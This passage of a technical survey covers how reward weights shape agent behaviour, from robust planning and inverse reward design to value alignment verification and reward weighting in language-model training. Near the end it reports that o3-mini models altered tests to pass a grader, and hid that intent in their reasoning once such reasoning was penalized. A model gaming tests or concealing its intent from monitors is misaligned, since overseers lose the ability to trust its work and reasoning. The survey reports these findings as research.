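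Xu and Mannor assume that the uncertain rewards in different states are independent and can change between visits to the same state. This makes sense for a machine's running costs, but it is too pessimistic for a weighted sum of features, where the same weights apply everywhere. If hay has weight h and carrot has weight 1 − h, a guinea pig that eats one unit of each gets a total of 1 whatever h is, ignoring discounting. But if h is between 0.3 and 0.7 and an adversary may choose it anew for each food, it can choose 0.3 for the hay and 0.7 for the carrot, which lowers the total to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, likewise warn that assuming independence gives the adversary too much power and can make policies overly cautious.

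### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

The methods so far take the set of possible weights as given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead infers a probability distribution over the true weights from the weights a designer wrote down. It treats the written weights as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment where the designer tested them.

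Let w̃ be the written weights and μ̃ the feature totals that a robot would obtain by following them in the training environment. The model assumes that a designer with true weights w* chooses w̃ with probability proportional to

exp(β w*·μ̃).

Designers are therefore more likely to write weights that lead to good behavior by their own standards, and a higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each w* after the robot has seen w̃.

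Two sets of written weights that lead to the same training behavior have the same μ̃, so they are equally likely. In effect, the robot learns from the behavior the weights produce in training, not from their numerical values. If the training map has no lava, every policy's lava total is zero, so the optimality region includes every value of the lava weight. The robot then cannot infer from a written lava weight of zero whether the designer minds lava.

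The researchers tested this on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. The inverse reward design robot sampled weight vectors from its distribution and planned for the worst of them. It reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written weights literally often drove through it.

In another test, two sensors gave matching terrain readings in training, but in the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot was drawn to the lava, while the cautious one went to the target that both sensors identified. The method also worked when the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier on the three familiar terrains and applied the reward weights to the classifier's output.

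Planning for the average of the sampled weights would not have made the robot cautious. A policy's value is linear in the weights, so its expected value over any distribution of weights equals its value at the mean weights. A robot that maximizes expected value therefore acts as if it were certain of the mean weights.

Planning for the worst case has a different problem, because the result depends on where each feature's zero is set. For the guinea pig with a hay weight between 0.5 and 1, maximin chooses location 3. Suppose the experimenter also puts one unit of carrot in the cage after every run, wherever the animal went. Location 1 is then worth 1 to every animal, while location 3 is worth only 0.6 to Chester, so maximin chooses location 1. But for any given animal, the extra carrot adds the same amount to every location, so it doesn't change which one the animal prefers.

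Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point. They compared several and got the best results by measuring each plan against the average features of the training behavior. Regret avoids the problem because its reference point is the best policy for the same weights, and that policy gains just as much from the extra carrot.

They also compared applying one worst-case weight vector to the whole route with choosing a new one at each step. Choosing at each step was more reliable, even though it is more pessimistic, because different sampled vectors can penalize different kinds of terrain. The whole-route version needs a single vector that penalizes them all.

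Gaps in the training environment can be handled by caution at test time or by training on cases that distinguish the possible goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes the second approach, studying agents that learn a substitute goal because it coincides with the true one in most training levels. An adversary selects levels where the agent's regret under the true goal is high, which tend to be levels where the two goals conflict. In a cheese-finding game where such levels made up 1% of the original mix, agents trained with the adversary learned the true goal. At some proportions of these levels, the adversarial methods succeeded while training on randomly drawn levels failed. This approach needs a correct reward during training, so it can make up for unrepresentative levels but not for wrong weights.

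### Average results and bad tails

A distribution over weights also allows compromises between the average and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximize

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average value over the worst cases).

The worst cases are the fraction 1 − α of possible rewards under which the policy does worst, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. The average over these cases is called the conditional value at risk.

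For example, suppose nine out of ten guinea pigs from a breeder have a hay weight of 0.7 and the tenth likes only carrot. Location 1 is worth 0.63 on average but nothing to the tenth animal, while location 3 is worth 0.60 to all of them. With α = 0.9, location 1 is better only if λ is above about 0.95, so an experimenter who gives the worst tenth an extra weight of more than about 0.05 should choose location 3.

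The researchers tested the method on a factory machine with four stages of aging. Doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high cost, which grew as the machine aged. They sampled 2,000 possible reward functions and set α to 0.99. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0, it replaced them some of the time in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate policies gave up a little average value for a large reduction in the worst losses.

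In a second test, an agent watched a demonstrator cross a grid on white cells while avoiding red ones. The demonstration showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much, and it didn't cover one corner of the grid. With λ = 0 and α = 0.95, the policy with the best value in the worst cases took a quicker route through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too. As with the extra carrot, changing the reference point changed which behavior counted as cautious. When the researchers measured each policy against the demonstrator instead, the cautious policy avoided red entirely, because the demonstrator had never entered a red cell and entering one risked doing much worse.

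Both versions are linear programs, and the method solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. It avoids the difficulty of exact minimax regret because it uses a finite sample of rewards and compares the agent with a fixed demonstrator. But its usefulness depends on the reward distribution. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), this distribution can come from demonstrations, from people's preferences between demonstrations, or from inverse reward design. If none of the sampled rewards penalizes a dangerous outcome, even λ = 0 gives no protection against it.

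### Is maximin too cautious?

Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case can produce absurd behavior, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway or a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring because it might be lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid good surprises, like a giant pot of gold. Xu and Mannor write that a maximin policy may be mediocre under every possible reward, and that it depends heavily on the exact limits of W, which people often choose somewhat arbitrarily.

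Experiments mostly support the charge. In Regan and Boutilier's question-asking tests, the minimax regret policies lost far less value under the true rewards than the maximin policies. After the first few questions, they even had higher guaranteed values, because regret had led to more useful questions. Brown and colleagues' method also did better than an earlier maximin method on average value and in the worst 5% of cases. That comparison is less informative because the earlier method also tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals, which made its behavior very random.

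However, maximin is much easier to compute, and adding an option that it doesn't choose never changes its choice. Adding such an option can change the choice under minimax regret. Suppose Louis the guinea pig has a hay weight between 0.5 and 1. Location 1 is the best single location by maximum regret. If the experimenter adds a fifth stash with two units of carrot and no hay, Louis could get a value of 1 there, so his maximum regret at location 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The best single location is now location 3, with a maximum regret of 0.4, even though Louis doesn't go to the new stash.

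The choice between maximin and minimax regret should depend on whether some level of value matters in itself. If a guinea pig falls ill whenever its food is worth less than 0.58 to it, then location 3 is the only single location that keeps every animal in this range healthy, and location 1, the minimax regret choice, would make Louis ill. If no such level exists, the zero point of the features is arbitrary, and the maximin choice can depend on something irrelevant, such as a carrot that every animal gets anyway.

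## Teaching and checking behavior through region boundaries

Someone who works alongside a robot needs to predict what it will do, and a list of its reward weights may not be enough. The robot can instead show what it does in a few well-chosen situations, or the person can test it with a few questions. Both approaches work because each choice the robot makes rules out some of the weights it might have.

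### What one demonstration rules out

An observer who sees an agent take an action and assumes it is optimal can infer that the agent's weights satisfy the Bellman inequalities comparing that action with the alternatives in the same state. A longer demonstration adds the inequalities for every state it visits. The weights that fit a demonstration therefore form a cone, which contains the policy's whole optimality region and may be much larger.

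Brown and Niekum show the difference on their six-cell grid, which has two rows of three cells. The goal is at the top left, the middle cell of the top row is grey, and the other cells are white. From the top right corner, an agent can reach the goal in two moves through the grey cell or in four moves around it. With γ = 0.9, and counting the starting cell and the goal, the detour is at least as good when

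w_white·(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w_white + γ·w_grey + γ²·w_white,

which simplifies to w_grey ≤ 2.539·w_white. If a white cell costs 1, the grey cell must cost at least 2.539. The only other condition for the policy to be optimal is that the white weight isn't positive, since otherwise the agent would put off reaching the goal to collect more reward.

An observer who sees the agent take the detour from the top right corner learns both conditions. If the agent instead starts in the middle of the bottom row, it goes left and then up. It heads straight for the goal, so the observer again learns that the white weight isn't positive. But the route through the grey cell would take just as many moves, so the agent's choice of route shows only that grey is no better than white. The observer might then guess weights of −1 for white and −2 for grey. These fit the demonstration but predict the wrong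 route from the top right corner, where going through the grey cell would give a return of −3.61 and the detour −4.10.

### Choosing a small set of demonstrations

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for a few demonstrations that together rule out every weight vector outside the policy's region:

1. Find the optimal policy for the teacher's weights and write down its Bellman inequalities.
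2. Remove the redundant inequalities with linear programs.
3. Generate a demonstration from each starting state and list the remaining inequalities that it reveals.
4. Pick the demonstration that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until all are covered.

When the goal is to reveal every inequality, the greedy rule can need more demonstrations than the smallest possible set by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities. Brown and Niekum state that the rule comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best possible teaching set, but that factor applies to a related problem, revealing as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations.

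The experiments tested the algorithm on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was one action in one state. A learner then estimated the weights and planned with them.

| How the teacher chose demonstrations | Mean number shown | States where the learner then acted wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| SCOT, keeping redundant inequalities | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
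| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% | Almost none |
| Shrinking the volume of possible weights | 8.5 | 18.6% | Nearly 3 hours |

The last method, by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, often stops too early. If it demonstrates two tied actions in the same state, the set of remaining weights has zero volume, so the method ends the teaching even though many different weights are still possible.

The number of wrong actions doesn't measure how bad they are. The learner's average loss was 0.015 after random demonstrations, compared with 0.555 for the volume method and 0.001 for SCOT. So most of the wrong actions it chose after random demonstrations were probably almost as good as the best ones.

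A learner can also draw conclusions from what a good teacher leaves out, because the teacher would have chosen different demonstrations if the weights were different. In a simulated ball-sorting task, a learner that reasoned this way learned more efficiently than one that treated the demonstrations as random samples of the policy.

### Teaching people a robot's trade-offs

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) apply these ideas to human learners in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. In their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point per action and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud. It first takes a detour of two extra actions to avoid the mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. Then it crosses the mud where a detour would take four extra actions, which shows that the penalty for mud is at most as large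 as the penalty for four. The two demonstrations are on opposite sides of the boundary where the robot's behavior changes.

On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of moves. Someone who knows that the penalty for mud is equivalent to between two and four actions can therefore predict every choice about a single patch without knowing the exact penalty. With three patches in a row, the exact penalty can matter. The robot would lose 9 points by crossing, so it takes a detour of eight actions, which loses only 8. A person who believes the penalty is 2.5 points per patch would expect crossing to lose only 7.5 points, and would wrongly predict that the robot crosses.

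The researchers recruited 206 people online and analyzed results from 204, 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned about two robots, one making deliveries and one that could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. The researchers told participants the features but not the weights, and disguised the objects as arbitrary colored shapes. After the teaching, participants predicted each robot's path in six new environments. Regret here is the reward the robot would lose by following the predicted path.

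| Group | Teaching | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| Partial loop | The same, plus tests after each lesson and corrections of wrong answers | 0.29 |
| Full loop | The same as partial, plus a new demonstration after a mistake and more tests until the person succeeds | 0.24 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with the open loop, and the median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. The partial loop did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the improvement came from the harder skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

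People in the full-loop group made better predictions than the others but did not rate their understanding higher, so asking people whether they understand a robot is a poor substitute for testing them. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), showed why tests during teaching might help. Lee and colleagues report that its selected demonstrations improved people's predictions about the ideas taught last but worsened their predictions about those taught first.

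These results are good evidence that adaptive teaching helps people predict what simple robots will do. But each task had only three features, the robots' moves always had the expected result, and participants knew every feature that mattered. The size of the improvement may be different for a car with 15 features and unpredictable traffic. Participants also predicted behavior under one fixed set of weights, while a designer needs to know how behavior would change if the weights changed.

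### Showing people the weights

None of the three groups saw the weights, so the study doesn't show whether giving people the weights would have worked as well. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) distinguishes explanations that describe the features and weights from those that describe behavior, and warns that people may not be able to work out a plan from the weights.

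*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many types of explanation in human experiments. Telling people the reward directly was effective whether the reward had few features or many. But people understood rewards with more features less well, and complete or nearly complete information increased their workload. Abstractions, which summarize the reward instead of listing every part, were the next most effective and reduced the workload for complex rewards. According to *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023), the abstractions in that study were made by hand, and generating them automatically was still an open problem.

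This is evidence that weights can be useful to people, but it depends on what "understanding" means. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's, and tested them in an experiment. A statistical analysis found two separate components: how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and how similar their policies are. In the guinea pig maze, a person could predict which stash an animal goes to without knowing any weights, or know that its hay weight is 0.62 and still predict the wrong stash. People who have just read the weights have an advantage on questions about the weights, but not necessarily on questions about behavior in a new environment.

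Reward-decomposition bars, another type of explanation, combine the weights with their consequences by showing how much of each type of reward the agent expects from each available action. With a linear reward, each bar is the weight times the expected total of the feature. For an animal with a hay weight of 0.62, location 1 would have a hay bar of 0.62, while location 3 would have a hay bar of 0.37 and a carrot bar of 0.23, for a total of 0.60. A reader can see from the bars that the two locations are nearly tied, but could not see this from the weights alone.

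*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well such bars helped 124 people, split into four groups, understand the agent. Only the group that saw both the bars and saliency maps, which highlight what the agent pays attention to, scored significantly better than the control group.

Explanations can also help people teach a robot. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real robot arm either acted out its current policy or told the participant which feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop. The participant then demonstrated the task. The researchers measured how well the robot behaved after learning from these demonstrations, which tests how well people taught the robot rather than how well they could predict it.

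### Testing whether another agent's weights are acceptable

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares its method to a driving test. It calls a robot aligned with a person in an environment if the robot's policy is optimal under the person's reward. The tester doesn't need to learn the robot's exact reward weights, only whether they lead to such a policy.

Suppose Louis, who weights hay and carrot equally, wants to test whether a robot would choose location 3 for him. If the robot prefers location 3 to both location 1 and location 2, its hay weight must be between 0.4 and 0.6 when its weights sum to 1. It then also prefers location 3 to location 4, so Louis needs only two questions.

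The preferences must be strict, because a robot that values location 3 and another location equally might go to the other one. Brown and colleagues therefore require that, under the robot's weights, every action that is optimal for the tester be strictly better than every action that isn't.

Any robot that meets this requirement is provably aligned if it maximizes a linear reward and uses the same features as the tester. The tester can check the requirement by reading the robot's weights, by asking for its rewards or values in enough states, or by asking which of two paths it prefers. In a grid where the goal has a reward of 50, each ordinary cell −1 and each water cell −50, two questions about paths are enough. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary cells, and the other checks that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

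When the tester is indifferent between actions, a robot that passes the test is still guaranteed to be aligned, but an aligned robot can fail. Suppose the tester's hay weight is 0.6, so locations 1 and 3 are equally good. A robot with a hay weight of 0.9 goes to location 1, which is fine for the tester, so the robot is aligned. It still fails the test because it values location 4 at 0.67 and location 3 at 0.60.

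A tester who can only watch the robot act and knows nothing about how it chooses can never be certain. A robot that picks one of four actions at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the only right action in each of ten states. More questions make this less likely but never rule it out. Brown and colleagues also tried practical tests of this kind. In one, the tester takes the demonstrations SCOT would use for teaching, hides the actions, and asks the robot what it would do in each state. This test was nearly perfect on random grids.

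When people can't state their own weights, software can estimate them from choices between paths and build a test from the answers. In a driving simulation with an artificial person, the best tests classified every set of weights correctly, one of them with only six questions. A first pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. The gap suggests that finding out what people want is the difficult part, although a pilot can't show how large the gap is in general.

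The assumption of shared features is the biggest weakness, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A robot's reward may also depend on a quantity that the tester doesn't measure. If the test questions never vary that quantity, the robot can pass them all and still behave differently when it does vary.

### Agreement in one environment can end in the next

In the maze with only locations 1 and 2, animals with hay weights of 0.55 and 0.9 both go to location 1, so the experimenter cannot tell them apart with any question about those two stashes. If the experimenter adds location 3, only the animal with weight 0.55 should go there.

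Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version. Suppose paths in a second environment differ in some combination of features that never varies in the first. Then even unlimited feedback in the first environment fails to rule out some weights that contradict feedback from the second. They prove this by changing the true weights in a direction that doesn't affect any comparison in the first environment. The contradiction may only be about which of two bad paths is worse, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best behavior changes.

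Two small grids with the same white and grey features but different layouts show that behavior can change too. The weights that fit all optimal behavior in the first grid are a strict subset of the weights that fit all optimal behavior in the second. A robot that learns only in the second grid may therefore choose weights that fail in the first, however many demonstrations it sees, while a robot that learns in the first will do well in both. Among 200 random six-cell layouts, some narrowed the weights to a thin wedge and others left a wide range.

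How much feedback narrows the possible weights also depends on its type. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them most, because each demonstration compares an action with all its alternatives. Comparisons between paths narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited, because they can also rank two bad paths. Such a ranking may not affect the best behavior in the current environment, but it can in another where the better paths are unavailable.

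Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to choose environments first and then feedback within them. They generated 50 plain grids and 50 grids with lava, and kept ten of each for testing. On the plain test grids, robots taught this way had no regret, while robots given the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments had substantial regret. On the lava grids, the method's regret was close to zero. With demonstrations, it needed only about four to six environments. The teacher was a program that knew the true weights and made no mistakes, and the test environments came from the same generator as the training ones. A person teaching a robot for an unfamiliar building would not have these advantages.

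The two small grids are stronger evidence for the narrower claim that agreement in one environment does not guarantee agreement in others. A single counterexample is enough to show this, and making the task more realistic would not undo it. A success rate from simple grids, however, is weak evidence of the success rate in a hospital or on a road.

Differences in learners' abilities can cause the same problem as differences in their environments. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, describe two learners choosing between a reward of 1 per step and a harder route to a reward of 2 per step. The first learner always succeeds at the difficult step. If the second succeeds only 5% of the time and γ = 0.9, it should take the smaller reward. A demonstration of the harder route teaches the first learner correctly, but the second may conclude that the larger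 reward is worth far more than it is. Lopes and Melo prove that whenever a demonstration leaves out at least one state, some two learners would derive different policies from it.

Brown and colleagues show that two specially built environments can be enough to test a robot for a whole family of environments with the same states and rewards. In each state, the robot can either stay there forever or accept a gamble between the tester's best and worst states. Suppose the tester's rewards run from 0 to 1 and a certain state is worth 0.6. In the first environment, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.59, so the robot should stay. In the second, the probability is 0.61, so it should gamble. If the robot makes both choices, its reward for that state, on the same scale, is within 0.01 of the tester's. If it does so in every state and γ is 0.9, its policy loses at most 0.2 in any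 environment in the family. (Brown and colleagues say that the discount factor may differ between environments, but the limit on the loss is larger where γ is higher.)

Each of the test's two questions asks for the robot's entire policy, so with 1,000 states the tester has to check nearly 2,000 choices. The tester must also be able to build environments with exactly the right odds, and the robot must pursue the same reward in them as it does everywhere else.

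## Randomized policies and trained language models

The regions describe agents that always take the best available option, but real agents often don't. An animal may go to its second-best stash, and an engineer may stop training a program before it reaches an optimum. As the reward weights change, the behavior of such agents can change gradually where the theory of exact optima predicts a jump.

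### From a jump to a slope

Suppose a guinea pig goes to location 1 with probability p and to location 3 otherwise, and its objective includes a bonus for randomness. The usual bonus is τ times the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when the choice is certain and highest for a fair coin toss. If location 1 is worth Δ more than location 3, the derivative of the objective with respect to p is Δ − τ ln(p/(1 − p)). Setting it to zero gives the odds of choosing location 1:

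p/(1 − p) = exp(Δ/τ).

In the maze, Δ is h − 0.6, where h is the hay weight. At h = 0.62 and τ = 0.01, the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1.

| Hay weight | Share of visits to location 1, no bonus | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0% | 1% | 38% |
| 0.59 | 0% | 27% | 47% |
| 0.61 | 100% | 73% | 52% |
| 0.62 | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 99% | 62% |

The jump at 0.6 is now a gradual change. Going from 10% to 90% of visits takes a change in h of about 4.4τ, which is 0.044 at τ = 0.01 (the middle column of percentages) and 0.44 at τ = 0.1 (the last column). A designer who changes weights in steps of 0.1 would still see something like a jump at τ = 0.01.

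When all four locations are available, the animal chooses each with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). At h = 0.62 and τ = 0.1, it goes to location 4 about 27% of the time, although no weights make that location the best choice.

The scale of the weights now matters, so two lists of weights with the same ratios can produce different behavior. Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies Δ by ten but doesn't change the bonus. At h = 0.62 and τ = 0.1, this raises the animal's probability of choosing location 1 over location 3 from 55% to 88%.

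Raising one weight still never reduces the expected amount of its feature. The earlier proof still works because each policy's bonus appears once on each side and cancels.

### Jumps at ties

Xu applies this theory to language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. As in the maze, the best value varies continuously, but the chosen policy can jump at ties.

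The proof starts with a reward under which several tokens tie, raises the value of one of them by ε, and uses the Bellman equation to find a reward that produces the new values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε anywhere, so the change can be arbitrarily small, yet the raised token is now the only best choice. A model that had chosen evenly among m tied tokens moves (m − 1)/m of its probability to the raised token, which is half with two tied tokens and 90% with ten.

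This proof lets the reward change separately for every state and action. A designer who can adjust only a few weights may not be able to do this. For example, if two proofs of a theorem have the same length, format and correct answer, and the reward depends only on those features, no change in the weights can give one a higher reward than the other.

Xu also proves that entropy regularization restores continuity. If no reward changes by more than ε, the share of probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

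ε / (2τ(1 − γ)).

With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, changing every reward by up to 0.001 can move at most 5% of the probability. Raising γ to 0.99 raises this limit to 50%. So continuity alone doesn't guarantee that small reward changes have small effects when an agent looks far ahead.

Randomizing lowers the average reward. In the maze with four locations and h = 0.62, the best location is worth 0.62, while the randomized policy earns an average of 0.617 at τ = 0.01 and 0.596 at τ = 0.1. For language models, Xu warns that a randomized policy will produce a subtly fabricated answer fairly often if the reward penalizes that answer too little.

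### Xu's evidence

Xu ran perturbation experiments on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each.

| Model | Safety reward model | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | All |
| 2 | Slightly modified | All |
| 3 | Original | About 200 ambiguous ones removed |

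Human annotators had found the removed prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Models 2 and 3 performed noticeably differently from model 1 on safety and human-values tests that differed from the training data. Xu presents this as strong evidence that the policy is brittle.

The experiments are a reason to check how sensitive a training setup is, but they don't show a discontinuity. Xu does not say how large the "slight" modification was and reports no repeated runs. Random sampling during training can make two runs with identical rewards differ, as Xu acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. Even if the modification did cause the difference, two points aren't enough to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The training also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with such a penalty the exact optimum varies continuously with the reward.

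Most of Xu's other evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to code with a grader that checked only whether tests passed, and the rate of attempts to cheat by altering the tests reached nearly 80%. In a related experiment, researchers also penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model then cheated less, but when it did cheat, its reasoning almost never revealed it. Xu describes this as an abrupt shift between strategies but notes that the size of the reward change is unknown.

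Another study found that training Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 14% to 28%, while the share of answers that followed all the user's instructions fell from 16% to 10%. These results fit Xu's view that models neglect what the reward leaves out, but a gradual change would produce the same before-and-after figures as a sudden one.

Xu also cites a method that controls the length of a model's reasoning with a penalty of 0.0003 for each token above or below a target. An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for being correct. The penalty is therefore not a small perturbation, although Xu treats it as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers.

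### Optimizing the wrong reward part of the way

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens when an agent optimizes a proxy, a reward that only approximates the true one. The explanation uses the state-action polytope, in which each point represents how often a policy takes each action in each state.

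Suppose training starts from a random policy and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The path is straight until it reaches a face of the polytope, where some action's frequency has fallen to zero. It then has to turn and continue along the face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises on the first stretch but may fall after a turn.

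The maze is a small example of this. The proxy has a hay weight of 0.62, and the animal is Louis, whose true hay weight is 0.5. Training starts with a 25% chance of each location.

| Point on the path | Chance of locations 1, 2, 3, 4 | Proxy value | Value to Louis | Proxy gain per unit of distance since the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.547 | 0.538 | – |
| Location 2 reaches zero | 36%, 0%, 33%, 31% | 0.603 | 0.548 | 0.194 |
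| Location 4 reaches zero | 71%, 0%, 29%, 0% | 0.614 | 0.529 | 0.024 |
| End | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.620 | 0.500 | 0.014 |

At first, training mostly moves probability away from location 2, which scores badly on the proxy and is below average for Louis. It then moves probability toward location 1 and away from locations that Louis prefers, which leaves him worse off than at the start.

The last column falls at every turn, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that it can never rise. They use this in an early-stopping rule, which needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the training direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy, it is within 90° of every possible true reward, so none of them can fall. The direction stays within 90° − θ as long as the gain per unit of distance is at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. The rule stops training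 when the gain drops below that threshold.

They measure θ after removing the part of each reward that no policy can affect. In the maze, this means subtracting the average value of the four locations. The weight vectors (0.62, 0.38) and (0.5, 0.5) are only 13.5 degrees apart, but the angle between the two rewards is 63 degrees, because much of each location's value is common to all four and is subtracted. With this θ, the threshold is 0.17, so training stops at the first turn. Louis gets 0.548, the most he can get on this path, although location 3 would give him 0.60.

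Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards and mixed them in different proportions to create proxies at different distances from the true reward. They varied how strongly the agent optimized by changing the entropy bonus or the randomness of its choices. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, out of 30,400 data points. This percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't predict the rate for rewards that people write.

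The early-stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It lost this much because the rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, even though most of them would have kept rising. If the true reward is farther from the proxy than θ, the guarantee does not hold.

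### Staying close to the starting model

A language model starts reinforcement learning with strong habits from its earlier training, and engineers often add a penalty for departing from them. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty: multiply each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. For two answers, this gives

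new odds = original odds × exp(Δ/β).

The formula is the same as in the maze, except for the original odds, which move the slope. If a guinea pig starts out choosing location 3 with 99% probability and β is 0.01, it becomes equally likely to choose location 1 at a hay weight of about 0.646, not 0.6. The weights and the food alone are therefore not enough to predict where the change happens. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

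The penalty prevents a jump, but the change can be almost as abrupt if β is small compared with the differences in reward. Under the usual penalty, if the best strategy starts at 10% probability, it reaches 99% when its lead in reward is about 6.8 times β. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for a version of the penalty that compares the two distributions in the opposite direction, where a lead of 90 times β is enough. With β = 0.001, the coefficient in Xu's experiments, the two leads are about 0.007 and 0.09.

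*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes the agent toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this push. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which leads the agent to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. At h = 0.62, an animal that could choose only between locations 1 and 3 would then go to location 1 about 51% of the time. This removes the threshold near 0.6, but the animal's preferences then hardly affect its choices.

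### Changing the weights in language model training

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varied a reward weight while training a language model. It started from GRPO, a common training algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO adds up each answer's weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average totals more likely.

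The division can cancel the effect of changing a weight. Suppose a model writes two answers, one correct but too long and the other short but wrong, and correctness has a weight of 1. Training favors the correct answer equally strongly whether the weight on length is 0.25 or 0.75, and favors the short answer only once that weight passes 1. Larger groups make the effect of the weight more gradual. Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately and then applies the weights.

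In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The weight on correctness was always 1, and the weight on length was 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, were over the limit. Training with equal weights reduced this to 2.1% under GRPO and 0.2% under GDPO. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed these rates by at most 1.3 percentage points, and they rose clearly only at 0.25.

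This looks like a region with a boundary somewhere between 0.5 and 0.25, but four settings are too few to tell whether the change was abrupt. Liu and colleagues attribute the flat part to a difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to write short answers much faster than correct ones. On a smaller model, the length reward was near its maximum after about 100 of the 500 training steps. Once every answer in a group is short, subtracting the group's average removes the length reward, so its weight has no effect on that group.

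Lowering the weight on length from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently increase the share of long answers. At an exact optimum, lowering this weight could never make more answers meet the limit, with or without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. The inconsistency may come from incomplete training, the way the algorithm standardizes rewards, chance, or differences between the training and test problems. So a designer can't assume that a small change in a weight will move behavior in the expected direction.

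Changing the definition of the reward had a larger effect. Short answers originally earned the length reward even if they were wrong. When they had to be correct to earn it, with the weights still equal, the share of AIME answers over the limit rose to 29.2% under GRPO and 12.3% under GDPO, and accuracy rose by 3.1 and 4.6 percentage points, respectively. Under the new definition, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of long answers.

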